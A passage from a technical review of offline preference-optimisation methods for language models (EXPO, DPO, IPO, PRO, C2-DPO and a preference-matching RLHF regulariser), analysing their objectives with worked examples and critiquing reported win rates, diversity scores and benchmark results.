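The dialogue test also included two methods from outside the ratio-based family: the reference-free loss from *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) and KTO, which uses unpaired responses, each labelled good or bad. Hu and colleagues write that EXPO "remains the top performer" against both, although in their caption for the same results they call it only "competitive". They are also more cautious in their lay summary for ICML than in the paper, writing that EXPO "matches or surpasses" DPO.

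The EXPO paper argues that the comparison is generous to SimPO and KTO because they have extra tunable settings. Those settings help only if they are tuned, and the paper lists one configuration for each of these baselines without describing a search. DPO and IPO both ran at β=0.1, although β has a different meaning in each loss. At that value, with one label per pair, IPO's optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by about 150, while DPO's optimum has no limit on this increase.

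EXPO's λ values follow a different pattern on each task, and the paper doesn't explain why. For two responses, the values used on the dialogues give a reference share of 0.2 in the regression loss and about 0.05 in the compositional loss. On the film reviews the order reverses, with shares of 0.01 and about 0.09. If Hu and colleagues chose these values for their win rates, EXPO had an advantage over baselines with standard settings, and if they didn't, the results suggest that EXPO isn't very sensitive to λ.

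### Llama 3 on AlpacaEval 2

The larger test is easier to assess because it comes with a table. Hu and colleagues trained Meng and colleagues' fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preference labels come from an AI model instead of people. They evaluated the resulting model on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2, using GPT-4 Turbo both to generate the competing answers and to judge which answers were better.

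| Method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model before preference training | 6.33% | 4.04% |
| DPO | 14.62% | 16.71% |
| IPO | 11.16% | 13.31% |
| EXPO (regression) | 14.64% | 20.32% |

EXPO and DPO have almost the same raw win rate. They differ by 0.02 percentage points, equivalent to less than one question out of 805. EXPO's advantage over DPO appears only after the length correction, where it leads by 3.6 points. Its lead over IPO is larger and appears in both the raw and length-corrected win rates.

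EXPO's length-controlled lead over DPO is slightly less than two standard errors of the difference, and its lead over IPO is nearly four. This rough calculation treats each judgement as a simple win or loss, which gives a win rate between 15% and 20% on 805 questions a standard error of about 1.3 points. The comparison is probably more precise than the calculation suggests, because the methods answered the same questions. However, the calculation leaves out the variation between training runs, which could be just as large as the sampling error.

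A higher score after the length correction usually means that the model wins with shorter answers. The regression loss might produce this for a reason that has little to do with preservation. Without length normalisation, a model trained with this loss barely learns from pairs whose probabilities are far apart, which tend to be the pairs whose lengths differ most. DPO initially weights every pair equally. If the labels favour long answers, a model trained with DPO would learn that preference fully, and one trained with EXPO would learn it only in part. Hu and colleagues don't report answer lengths, so this is only a guess, but it would be easy to check.

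For DPO and IPO, Hu and colleagues used the best settings that Meng and colleagues had reported, which is a sensible way to avoid weak baselines. But limited computing power led them to use a different batch size, and the best learning rate often changes with batch size. They warn that their numbers may not be comparable with earlier work because of the different batch size and changes to AlpacaEval. EXPO's λ of 0.2 is the value they had used on the dialogues, so they probably didn't tune it heavily for this test.

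The table omits the compositional loss, KTO and SimPO. SimPO is the most noticeable omission because the starting model and baseline settings came from the SimPO paper.

### What a win rate can show

These win rates, like those for Pre-DPO and IRPO, don't measure preservation or interpolation. A method that behaved exactly as EXPO's theory predicts should often have a lower win rate than DPO.

Consider the dialogue test applied to the A/B example. The opponent is the preferred response from a random comparison, so it is A 80% of the time. Suppose that the judge prefers A to B 80% of the time, as the population does, and that identical answers count as half a win. The preference-matching policy then wins 50% of the time, and the policy that always answers A wins 56%.

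DPO's move from 0.8 to 0.941 on the matched prompt would therefore raise its win rate. If EXPO wins more often than DPO on real data, the explanation must be something other than the two propositions, such as how each loss behaves early in training or how well it generalises from single labels. That could still be a good reason to use EXPO.

One could also argue that the fault lies with the two criteria. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that the only evaluation of a generative model that respects both people's preferences and how common each response is in the data is a form of win rate. They conclude that preference learning should be understood through win rates. On that view, the AlpacaEval table measures the right thing, and a method that keeps A at 0.8 wins less often than it could. Hu and colleagues can't comfortably treat the single-answer policy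 as a failure while relying on win rates as evidence, because that policy isn't a failure if win rate is what matters, and these experiments don't test how well a method matches preferences.

A direct test of preservation would need many labels per pair, to show which prompts the reference model already handles well. Anthropic's dialogues have only one label per pair. Short answers, such as multiple-choice opinions from a large survey, would work better because length doesn't dominate the model's odds between them. The experimenter could then compare the model's probabilities before and after training with the share of people who chose each answer.

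### Diversity of responses

Among the language-model experiments, the measurement of response diversity comes closest to testing interpolation. Hu and colleagues generated 25 responses to each test prompt from Anthropic's dialogues and calculated four scores. Entropy, here divided by response length, measures how unpredictable the responses are. Self-BLEU measures how much the responses to a prompt overlap in wording, so a lower score means more variety. Distinct-1 is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and distinct-2 is the same ratio for two-word sequences.

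| Measure | DPO | EXPO (compositional) | EXPO (regression) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (higher means more variety) | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| Self-BLEU (lower means more variety) | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Distinct-1 (higher means more variety) | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Distinct-2 (higher means more variety) | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

Both EXPO losses do better than DPO on all four measures, as the theory predicts. The agreement between the measures is reassuring, but the differences are modest. At a self-BLEU of 0.88, the 25 responses still share most of their phrasing.

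It's also unclear what the differences in diversity mean. Distinct-1 and distinct-2 fall as texts get longer, because words repeat, so EXPO could score higher just by writing shorter responses. The comparison uses only one β for DPO, and a larger β would probably have made DPO more diverse by keeping it closer to the reference model. Showing that EXPO offers a better trade-off would require comparing the methods at equal win rates, or plotting diversity against win rate over a range of settings. The table also omits the reference model, so we can't tell whether EXPO preserved that model's diversity or DPO reduced it.

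More diversity doesn't necessarily mean a closer match to preferences, because a policy that became more random everywhere would improve on all four measures, even on prompts where nearly everyone prefers the same answer.

### No independent replication

Only Hu and colleagues appear to have published tests of EXPO, so the evidence for it consists of the experiments above and an earlier version in their 2024 preprint. There they ran the same synthetic tests and trained Pythia on the dialogues with the compositional loss, which they called TYPO at the time.

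At least two unrelated methods are also called EXPO, and their results are not evidence about the losses discussed here. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) introduces one that improves models already trained with DPO or RLHF, without further training, and reports AlpacaEval 2 results for twelve models. Another, in *expo* (2026), is a reinforcement-learning method for mathematical reasoning.

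### Offline and online training

The experiments compare EXPO only with other *offline* methods, which learn from a fixed set of responses collected before training. RLHF with PPO is *online*, since it trains on new responses from the policy. The experiments don't show whether a developer should use an offline method at all, because they include no online methods for comparison.

The argument for online training is that offline losses don't measure whether a response outside the dataset is good or bad. If training shifts probability onto such a response, an online method will soon generate it and get a score for it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that several papers from 2024 and 2025 found online training better, but give three reasons to keep studying offline methods.

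Their first reason is that these comparisons mostly used DPO or close relatives as the offline method, so a better offline loss might change the result. For example, they note that Xu and colleagues (2024) argued that DPO does worse than PPO partly because it doesn't use unlabelled prompts, and that EXPO's compositional loss can use such prompts in its KL term. This is true, but PPO uses the prompts to learn which new responses score well, whereas EXPO's KL term would only use them to keep the policy close to the reference, which wouldn't improve the answers. Hu and colleagues also haven't compared EXPO with PPO, so their first reason remains an untested possibility.

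The second reason is that many of the same papers recommend running DPO itself online or in rounds, with fresh responses and labels each time, so the choice of loss still matters. The A/B example makes this argument stronger than Hu and colleagues claim. Suppose each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, and people always prefer A 80% of the time. Starting from the even reference, DPO at β=1 raises A's probability to 0.8, then 0.941, then 0.985, because each round multiplies the odds by 4. EXPO with a reference share of 0.2 raises it to 0.74, then 0.788, then 0.798. DPO overshoots further with each round after the first, while EXPO gets closer to 0.8. Iterative training is therefore a good place to test whether EXPO's theoretical advantage matters in practice.

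The third reason is simplicity. Offline training is much easier to run, may come with convergence guarantees, and suits prototypes and teams with limited computing power. These advantages apply to DPO as much as to EXPO.

More recent evidence suggests that part of the problem with offline DPO is how easily it memorises labels. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment on Anthropic's dialogues in which the preference labels were randomised, so there was nothing to learn. A separate reward model's loss stayed near that of random guessing, as it should. DPO drove its training loss close to zero at every β, while its held-out loss rose.

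The paper attributes this to how each model produces a reward. The separate reward model passes its final representation of a response through a single linear layer that outputs one number. DPO's implicit reward is a sum of log-ratios, one for each token, computed from an output layer with separate weights for every word in the vocabulary, so it can fit far more patterns, including meaningless ones. This supports Azar and colleagues' suggestion that RLHF benefits from reward models that underfit. However, random labels are an extreme case. The experiment shows how much DPO can memorise, but it doesn't measure how much DPO memorises when most labels are informative.

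EXPO probably shares this weakness, because its human term scores a response by the policy's own log-probability, which is also a sum over tokens from the same output layer. The reference term would keep the memorised preferences finite, so the damage should be smaller than with DPO. But removing the reference from the reward doesn't reduce the number of patterns the policy can fit. Running EXPO on the same randomised labels would be an easy way to test this.

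## PRO and the regulariser over all responses

When a prompt has only two possible responses, lowering B's probability must raise A's, so the odds between them determine the whole policy. A language model always has other responses available. Suppose our prompt has a third response, C, that nobody has compared with anything, and the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. People prefer A to B 80% of the time, as before. At β=1, DPO's loss is lowest when A is four times as likely as B, which is true of both of these policies:

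| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Displaced | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

Both policies have an average loss of 0.500. The balanced policy is what a developer would expect. The displaced policy reduces A's probability to a fifth of its former value and answers C 90% of the time, although nobody has judged C.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this fault *likelihood underdetermination*. A loss on pairs can fix the ratio between the labelled responses' probabilities without fixing the probabilities themselves. IPO and the other GPO losses have the same fault. χPO's link gives the two policies different losses, but a single condition on a pair still can't determine both probabilities.

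EXPO's compositional loss distinguishes the balanced policy from the displaced one, but its regression loss does not. In the compositional loss, the human term is 0.500 for both policies, but the KL term is 0.18 for the balanced policy and 1.54 for the displaced one. At λ=0.25, the exact optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and C stays at 0.2 for every positive λ. The regression loss depends only on the policy's preference for A over B, which is 0.8 in both cases, so the loss is the same for both policies. It would differ if people also compared A with C, because the preference for A over C is 0.76 for the balanced policy and 0.08 for the displaced one. Hu and colleagues used the regression loss for their largest language-model test, so the version of EXPO with the best published result has the same gap as DPO.

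### When preferred responses lose probability

A loss that doesn't determine a single solution doesn't necessarily lead to a bad one. If each response had its own adjustable logit (the score a model turns into a probability), gradient descent on DPO's loss would raise A's logit, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. Training would end with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. In a network, however, responses share parameters, so a step that widens the gap between A's and B's logits also changes C's.

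Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, work out where the probability goes. In the simplest case, each response is a single token. The network turns the prompt into a vector $h$, and the logit of token $z$ is the inner product of $h$ with that token's own vector $W_z$. Preference training moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$, which changes the logit of every token in proportion to

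$$\langle W_z,\;W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle.$$

For example, suppose the vectors have one dimension, which represents agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ by −1 − (−2) = +1, towards agreement. The logit of "No" falls, that of "Never" falls twice as fast, and that of "Yes" rises. If "No", "Never" and "Yes" are our A, B and C, and only $h$ moves, their probabilities are 0.11, 0.03 and 0.86 when "No" becomes four times as likely as "Never", which is almost the same as the displaced policy.

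Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model on the preferred one-word answers, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows some of their results, each averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token, start and low point | Tokens that gained most |
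|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, and variants of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, and variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and variants of Sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of Yes |

The largest drop, in the last row, was harmless because the probability went to "yes" with different capitalisation or a leading space. The damage occurred when the two labelled answers were close in meaning. Because there was only one prompt and the answers were one token long, conflicting examples and long responses, the causes proposed in earlier papers, can't have caused it. The same thing happened with IPO and in models that had skipped the fine-tuning.

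For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the network's internal vectors. They add up the vectors at each position of a response, take the inner product of the two responses' sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They trained models with DPO on groups of 512 examples from UltraFeedback, chosen from different parts of the score's range. The preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Whether DPO suppresses the preferred response therefore depends heavily on the pairs in the data.

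Their most worrying experiment trained two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe prompts. They had each model answer every prompt twice, marked refusals as preferred, and trained the model on the resulting pairs with DPO. The models were already fairly safe, so for over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Training rewarded only refusals, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the fall.

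Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses prevented the fall. Keeping only the 5% of examples whose two responses were least similar (adjusted for length) worked better and raised refusal rates further. Razin and colleagues conclude that developers should choose pairs whose responses differ clearly, but acknowledge that displacement is probably often harmless in general instruction-following, where DPO has done well.

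Guo and colleagues object that such explanations focus on how training proceeds and overlook a limitation of the loss. I think the two accounts are compatible, because a line of policies all have the same loss, and the network's geometry determines which of them training reaches.

### Splitting DPO's loss

To find what the loss is missing, Guo and colleagues rewrite it. As before, $u$ is the difference between two responses' implicit rewards and $p$ the share of people who prefer the first. Because $\log\sigma(u)-\log\sigma(-u)=u$, the average DPO loss on the pair equals

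$$-\big(p-\tfrac12\big)u+K(u)+\log 2,\qquad K(u)=-\tfrac12\log\big[4\,\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)\big].$$

The first term rewards the policy for favouring the preferred response. $K(u)$ is the KL divergence from an even split to the preference that the implicit rewards predict. It is zero when $u=0$, grows in both directions, and doesn't involve the labels at all. (IPO has the same first term, up to scale, with a quadratic in place of $K$.)

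The first term, averaged over pairs drawn from a distribution $\mu$, is $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)]$ up to a constant, where $s(y)$ is the response's win rate against other responses, minus one half. Guo and colleagues call this averaged term the *optimizer* and the average of $K$ the *regularizer*.

If μ gives every response some probability, the regulariser is zero only when the policy equals the reference. But developers compute the loss on labelled pairs alone. In the example, that leaves only the comparison of A with B, where $K$ is 0.22 for both policies. The other comparisons, A with C and B with C, would add 0.13 in total for the balanced policy and 2.47 for the displaced one. Developers could include these comparisons, since $K$ needs no labels.

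The split also explains why DPO has no finite optimum on data with one label per pair. When the label is unanimous, the first term favours a larger reward margin with a slope of ½. The slope of $K$ in the opposite direction approaches ½ but never reaches it, so increasing the margin always lowers the loss. Extra comparisons with unlabelled responses would add the regularisation needed to limit the margin.

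### How PRO restores the regulariser

Proximalized preference optimisation (PRO) estimates the optimizer from the labelled data and extends the regulariser to all responses, with its own weight α:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\mu}\big[\hat s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\big[K(u)\big].$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the distribution of labelled responses and $\hat s$ is the score estimated from the data. Guo and colleagues prove that at the optimum, if one exists, every unlabelled response has the same policy-to-reference ratio. The ratio is higher for responses with a positive score and lower for those with a negative score. With a single labelled pair, the preferred response must gain probability, because it has the largest ratio and the ratios average to 1 under the reference. With many labelled responses, a weakly preferred one could still lose probability.

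Summing $K$ over every possible response is infeasible, and Guo and colleagues estimate that sampling responses is 10 to 100 times slower than training. They instead treat all the unlabelled responses as one item, the *hyper response* $H$. Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, so the calculation needs only probabilities that DPO already computes. They prove that this doesn't change the optimal probabilities of the labelled responses or the optimal total probability of the unlabelled ones.

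For pairwise labels, a particular choice of μ and α gives PRO-P, which has the same gradient as DPO trained on the labelled pairs plus invented pairs in which each labelled response ties with $H$. These ties guarantee a finite optimum because each counts as half a win for each side, so no group of responses is without a win.

In the three-response example, C is the hyper response. Suppose μ gives C half of the probability and β=1. When people are known to prefer A 80% of the time, PRO-P's optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.52, 0.28 and 0.19. With a single label for A, the probabilities are 0.61, 0.21 and 0.18. PRO's one change therefore gives the unlabelled response a definite probability and stops a single label from driving B's probability to zero. PRO-P also moves the policy less than DPO at the same β. In the known-preference case, PRO-P multiplies the reference's odds of A over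 B by 1.84, while DPO multiplies them by 4.

Unlike the responses in the small example, a response of realistic length has a tiny probability, so $H$ contains almost all of the probability under both policies and its ratio is almost exactly 1. Comparing a labelled response with $H$ then amounts to a penalty on that response's own log-ratio. The penalty keeps the labelled response from losing probability, but it doesn't change when probability shifts from one unlabelled response to another. Guo and colleagues accept this limitation because most unlabelled responses start out extremely improbable and their total probability is fixed.

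That defence is weaker for refusals. A model can phrase a refusal in many ways, and the fall in refusal rates that Razin and colleagues measured probably included a shift from refusals outside the dataset to harmful answers that were also outside it. Such a shift would not change PRO's regulariser. It would change the compositional EXPO loss, because the KL term uses responses generated by the reference model, which would include many ordinary refusals. Training with PRO on the same refusal data would show how much this matters.

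### Feedback types and results

The optimizer needs only a score for each response, so PRO can use other kinds of feedback. For binary labels (good or bad) or numerical ratings, the score is the response's average feedback minus the overall average. KTO can't use ratings. Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) can, but it doesn't accept binary labels.

Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic's dialogues at β=0.1 and measured answer length and win rate during training. DPO's answers grew much longer and its win rate fell sharply, while PRO's stayed steady. They treat growing length as a sign that a model is exploiting the loss, but it isn't a clean sign of underdetermination, because KTO's answers also doubled in length, from about 114 to 236, although its loss doesn't depend only on the difference within a pair. Their finding that PRO raised the probabilities of preferred responses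 with every type of feedback is more direct support.

Comparing PRO-P with DPO is nearly a controlled test of the missing regulariser, since the two differ only by the invented ties. But those ties also weaken the effect of each label, so PRO-P is gentler than DPO at the same β of 0.1. For the dialogues, Guo and colleagues varied β from 0.1 down to 0.001, and PRO continued to do well. They didn't test values above 0.1, where DPO might have been more stable.

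They also trained a version of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and reported each method's best results over the same range of β. PRO-B is the version for binary labels:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 19.80% | 18.36% | 5.52 | 19.22 |
| KTO | 14.60% | 17.39% | 5.98 | 25.69 |
| NCA | 13.43% | 17.21% | 6.03 | 26.43 |
| PRO-P | 19.56% | 20.21% | 6.06 | 29.02 |
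| PRO-B | 21.48% | 20.46% | 6.06 | 30.13 |

MT-Bench scores multi-turn conversations, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. On AlpacaEval 2, PRO-P and DPO score almost the same before the length correction, as EXPO and DPO did in Hu and colleagues' test. After the correction, the gap is about two points, which is within sampling error. The ten-point difference on IFEval is more convincing. On ARC, a set of science questions, DPO scored slightly higher than PRO-P, at 61.8 against 61.3.

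The most informative test of the regulariser used badly unbalanced data. Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the good responses in Anthropic's dialogues and trained on the rest. With α=2.5, PRO-B won only 5.6% of comparisons and produced repetitive nonsense. Raising β tenfold or a hundredfold didn't fix this. Raising α to 17.5, which strengthens the regulariser without changing the implicit reward, increased the win rate to 57.2%, slightly above the 53.4% that PRO-B achieved with the full dataset. KTO won 22.6%. The 57.2% is somewhat inflated because it is the best of four settings, but the improvement is far too large to result from selection alone, so weighting the regulariser separately evidently has an effect that adjusting β can't reproduce.

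With numerical ratings, PRO matched or beat NCA on most benchmarks. PRO's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 45.9 to 49.5 with four rated responses per prompt instead of two.

### C2-DPO: a limit on what leaves the pair

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, approach the same gap from RLHF's objective. They keep the reward but apply the KL penalty only to the responses in the dataset:

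$$\max_\pi\ \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_{y\in S}\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $S$ is the set of labelled responses. For a labelled response, the optimum satisfies $\beta\log\rho(y)=r(y)-\nu-\beta$, where ν is the same for all responses to the prompt and at least as large as the highest reward outside $S$. The constants cancel in the difference between two labelled responses, so the usual derivation leads to exactly the same DPO loss. DPO's loss therefore can't distinguish an objective that protects the whole distribution from one that protects only the labelled responses.

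The two objectives have very different optima. If some unlabelled response has at least as high a reward as a labelled one, the restricted penalty cuts the labelled response's probability to at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its reference value. If C has the same reward as A in the example, then at β=1 the restricted objective gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.15, 0.04 and 0.82, while RLHF gives them 0.57, 0.14 and 0.29. A is four times as likely as B under both policies, but the restricted objective lowers A's probability relative to the reference, while RLHF raises it.

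Asadi and colleagues say that this hints at why DPO lowers the probabilities of both labelled responses. The explanation is incomplete because DPO training doesn't optimise the restricted objective. It minimises a loss that both optima satisfy equally well, so something else must determine which one training reaches. Razin and colleagues' analysis of the network explains this selection. Asadi and colleagues also found that a larger β kept DPO closer to its reference on responses that the trained model generated, so in practice DPO restrains the policy to some extent outside the dataset.

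Their remedy, C2-DPO, adds a penalty to DPO's loss that ties the pair's combined probability to its reference value. One version penalises changes in the sum $\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l)$, measured on a log scale. In the example, that penalty is zero for the balanced policy and selects it exactly. The other version constrains the sum of the logarithms instead, with the penalty

$$\lambda\big(\log\rho_\theta(y_w)+\log\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)^2.$$

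(This λ is unrelated to EXPO's.) The bracket is proportional to the sum of the two implicit rewards, so one response's reward must rise by roughly as much as the other's falls. This causes a problem in the example here. At β=1, A's probability doubles to 0.8 and B's halves to 0.2, which leaves nothing for C. The problem wouldn't arise with long responses because their probabilities are so small.

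Asadi and colleagues set λ to $2\times10^{-4}$, which is enough for long texts because a combined fall of 100 in the two log-ratios would add 2 to the loss. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare its answers with those of a DPO model on 200 prompts. All four variants of C2-DPO beat DPO on average over ten random seeds, and the logarithmic ones did best. On MT-Bench, C2-DPO also beat three other methods designed to stop the fall in probabilities. It improved on DPO with a 13-billion-parameter model and in summarising Reddit posts as well.

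C2-DPO corrects less of DPO's behaviour than PRO does. With one label preferring A to B, the version that holds their total probability constant ends with A at 0.8, B at 0 and the third response at 0.2 at every β. B still falls to 0 because the constraint leaves DPO's own term free to move all of the pair's probability to A.

### Between DPO and an explicit objective

Like an explicit objective, PRO has a separate regulariser with its own weight, which uses no labels and covers responses outside the dataset. But this regulariser measures distance from the reference through differences between implicit rewards, so PRO keeps both the ratio and the reparameterisation. It is better described as a completed form of DPO, because if people had labelled every pair of responses often enough, DPO's loss would already contain the full regulariser and would be the same as PRO's loss at α=1.

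PRO therefore has the faults that DPO shares with ideal RLHF. If the balanced policy is the reference on another prompt where people again prefer A to B 80% of the time, it already matches the human odds between A and B. PRO-P at β=1 still multiplies those odds by 1.84, as it does for the even reference, which raises A's share of the pair from 0.80 to 0.88. When people are evenly split, every score is zero and PRO leaves the reference unchanged, however biased it is. As β goes to zero, the policy in the example moves all its probability to A. C2-DPO behaves the same way because its loss includes a DPO term.

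The missing regulariser and the failure to preserve a good reference are thus separate problems, and a loss can solve either without the other. Of the losses in this example, only EXPO's compositional loss solves both.

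## RLHF with a reward model and a preference-matching regulariser

PRO and C2-DPO repair DPO's loss but keep the optimum that DPO shares with RLHF. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao et al., 2024) changes that optimum within RLHF itself, keeping the separate reward model and replacing only the KL penalty. Its method has no implicit reward, so it shows how much of the problem comes from the KL penalty alone. The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* has since published the paper, according to the University of Pennsylvania's biostatistics department.

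### Reward plus entropy

Xiao and colleagues ask which regularisers make the preference-matching policy optimal. Suppose each response earns a bonus $R(\pi(y))$ that depends only on how probable the policy makes it. For one prompt, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \sum_y \pi(y)\big[r(y)+R(\pi(y))\big].$$

Since the probabilities must add up to one, the optimum satisfies $r(y)+R(\pi(y))+\pi(y)R'(\pi(y))=c$ for every response, with the same constant $c$. Under the preference-matching policy, $r(y)$ equals $\log\pi(y)$ plus a constant. Substituting this gives a differential equation for $R$, and its solution is

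$$R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

Neither constant affects the optimum. $C_1$ adds the same amount to every policy's score, and the average of $C_2/\pi(y)$ is just $C_2$ times the number of responses. That leaves $-\log\pi(y)$, whose average is the policy's entropy. The objective is then reward plus entropy, which we can rewrite as

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\big[r(y)-\log\pi(y)\big]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\log\sum_y e^{r(y)},$$

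where $\pi^*$ is the preference-matching policy. The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so the best choice is $\pi^*$ itself.

In the A/B example, A's reward exceeds B's by log 4. If $a$ is the probability of A, the slope of the objective is $\log 4-\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, which is zero when the odds of A are 4 to 1, so the optimum is $a=0.8$. It is the same for the matched and the even reference, because the reference doesn't appear in the objective.

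Ordinary RLHF and the preference-matching method can use the same reward model and reinforcement-learning algorithm. With accurate rewards and exact optimisation, ordinary RLHF approaches the single answer as β falls, while the preference-matching method stays at 0.8. The single-answer limit therefore comes from RLHF's regulariser, and a developer can avoid it by changing the regulariser and keeping the reward model. The preference-matching method also passes the preservation test, but it can't interpolate because no setting returns the policy to the reference.

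The entropy bonus must have a weight of exactly 1 for the policy to match the preferences. At a weight of 0.5, A's probability rises to 0.941, and it approaches 1 as the weight goes to zero. Scaling up the reward has the same effect as lowering the weight. Xiao and colleagues divide the learned reward by β in their experiments and try β=0.1, reasoning that the rescaled reward may be closer to the true one. If the learned reward was already accurate, dividing it by 0.1 would exaggerate preferences as much as DPO does at β=0.1 with a reference model that gives both answers equal probability.

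The new regulariser also does not help when each pair has only one label, since an unpenalised reward model still leads to a policy that gives only one answer. With the earlier penalty of $0.05g^2$ on the reward gap, A's probability is 0.837 whatever the reference policy.

### Too many possible texts

When Xiao and colleagues applied this objective to a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, the model stopped producing readable text. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. The gap was smaller for Llama-2-7B, whose perplexity was 7.15, compared with 5.48 after ordinary RLHF.

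They suggest that the cause is the number of possible responses, nearly all of which are meaningless. Each of the roughly $10^{470}$ strings of 100 tokens gets a probability proportional to $e^{r}$. For the meaningless strings to have less total probability than one good answer, their rewards would have to be about 1,080 lower, but a 99% preference corresponds to a difference of only 4.6. Exact matching would therefore make the policy produce nonsense almost all the time, even if the reward model reliably scored sensible responses above meaningless ones.

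The KL penalty avoids this because the reference already gives meaningless strings almost no probability. Xiao and colleagues therefore reintroduce the reference to decide which responses count as normal text. If the reference gives a response a probability of at least τ (α in their paper), the bonus remains $-\log\pi(y)$. Below the threshold, it becomes $-\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, the ordinary KL penalty at β=1. They prove that the optimum still matches preferences among responses that meet the threshold.

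The threshold can exclude a minority answer as well as nonsense. With τ at 0.1, the A/B optimum is 0.8 from both references. With τ at 0.3, the matched reference's probability of 0.2 for B falls below the threshold, so B's weight is still multiplied by 0.2 but A's is no longer multiplied by 0.8. The odds for A become 20 to 1, a probability of 0.952, which is slightly further from 0.8 than ordinary RLHF's 0.941.

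### Results with the adjusted method

Xiao and colleagues trained both models on Anthropic's dialogues. They used 20% of the data for fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning. To measure matching, they generated two responses to each test prompt and calculated the KL divergence from the policy's pairwise preference to the reward model's. The table shows their results at β=1, the only value at which the reward isn't rescaled:

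| Model | Method | Matching divergence | Average length | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary RLHF | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B | Threshold 0.5 | 1.62 | 227 | 5.08 | 0.96 |
| Llama-2-7B | Threshold 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-7B | Threshold 0.1 | 1.71 | 256 | 10.73 | 0.56 |
| OPT-1.3B | Ordinary RLHF | 1.17 | 89 | 6.64 | 1.84 |
| OPT-1.3B | Threshold 0.5 | 0.89 | 241 | 6.78 | 1.57 |
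| OPT-1.3B | Threshold 0.3 | 0.97 | 257 | 7.94 | 1.20 |
| OPT-1.3B | Threshold 0.1 | 1.10 | 256 | 20.82 | 0.60 |

The divergence fell in all 18 settings that Xiao and colleagues tried, by between 7% and 41%. The "29% to 41% improvement" in the abstract refers to the best setting for each model. The divergence is still large. A policy that gave equal probability to the two responses in every pair would have a divergence of 0.22 where the reward model prefers one response 80% of the time, and would reach 1.6 only where that preference is 99%. The paper describes the reward model's preferences as fairly spread out, so even the best Llama policy probably matched them worse than an equal-probability policy would have.

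Length may explain much of this. The paper found that the reference's own pairwise preferences were mostly close to 0 or 1, and tentatively attributes this to differences in length between the two responses. The adjusted method also more than doubled the average response length, apparently to the generation limit. An entropy bonus on whole responses encourages longer ones, because every extra token adds to $-\log\pi(y)$.

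The fall in entropy is surprising for a method that rewards entropy. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold focuses the policy on responses that are already probable under the reference model. But the reported values of around 1, for answers of 100 tokens or more, must be averages per token. Multiplying by length gives Llama a total entropy of about 200 at a threshold of 0.3, compared with about 113 under ordinary RLHF. Total entropy seems to have risen because the responses got longer, not because they became more varied.

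A 100-token answer never has a probability anywhere near 0.1, so applying the thresholds to whole responses would have left ordinary RLHF unchanged. The experiments presumably applied them to single tokens, or to some average over tokens, which the theorem about whole responses doesn't directly cover.

### Online training with entropy instead of a reference

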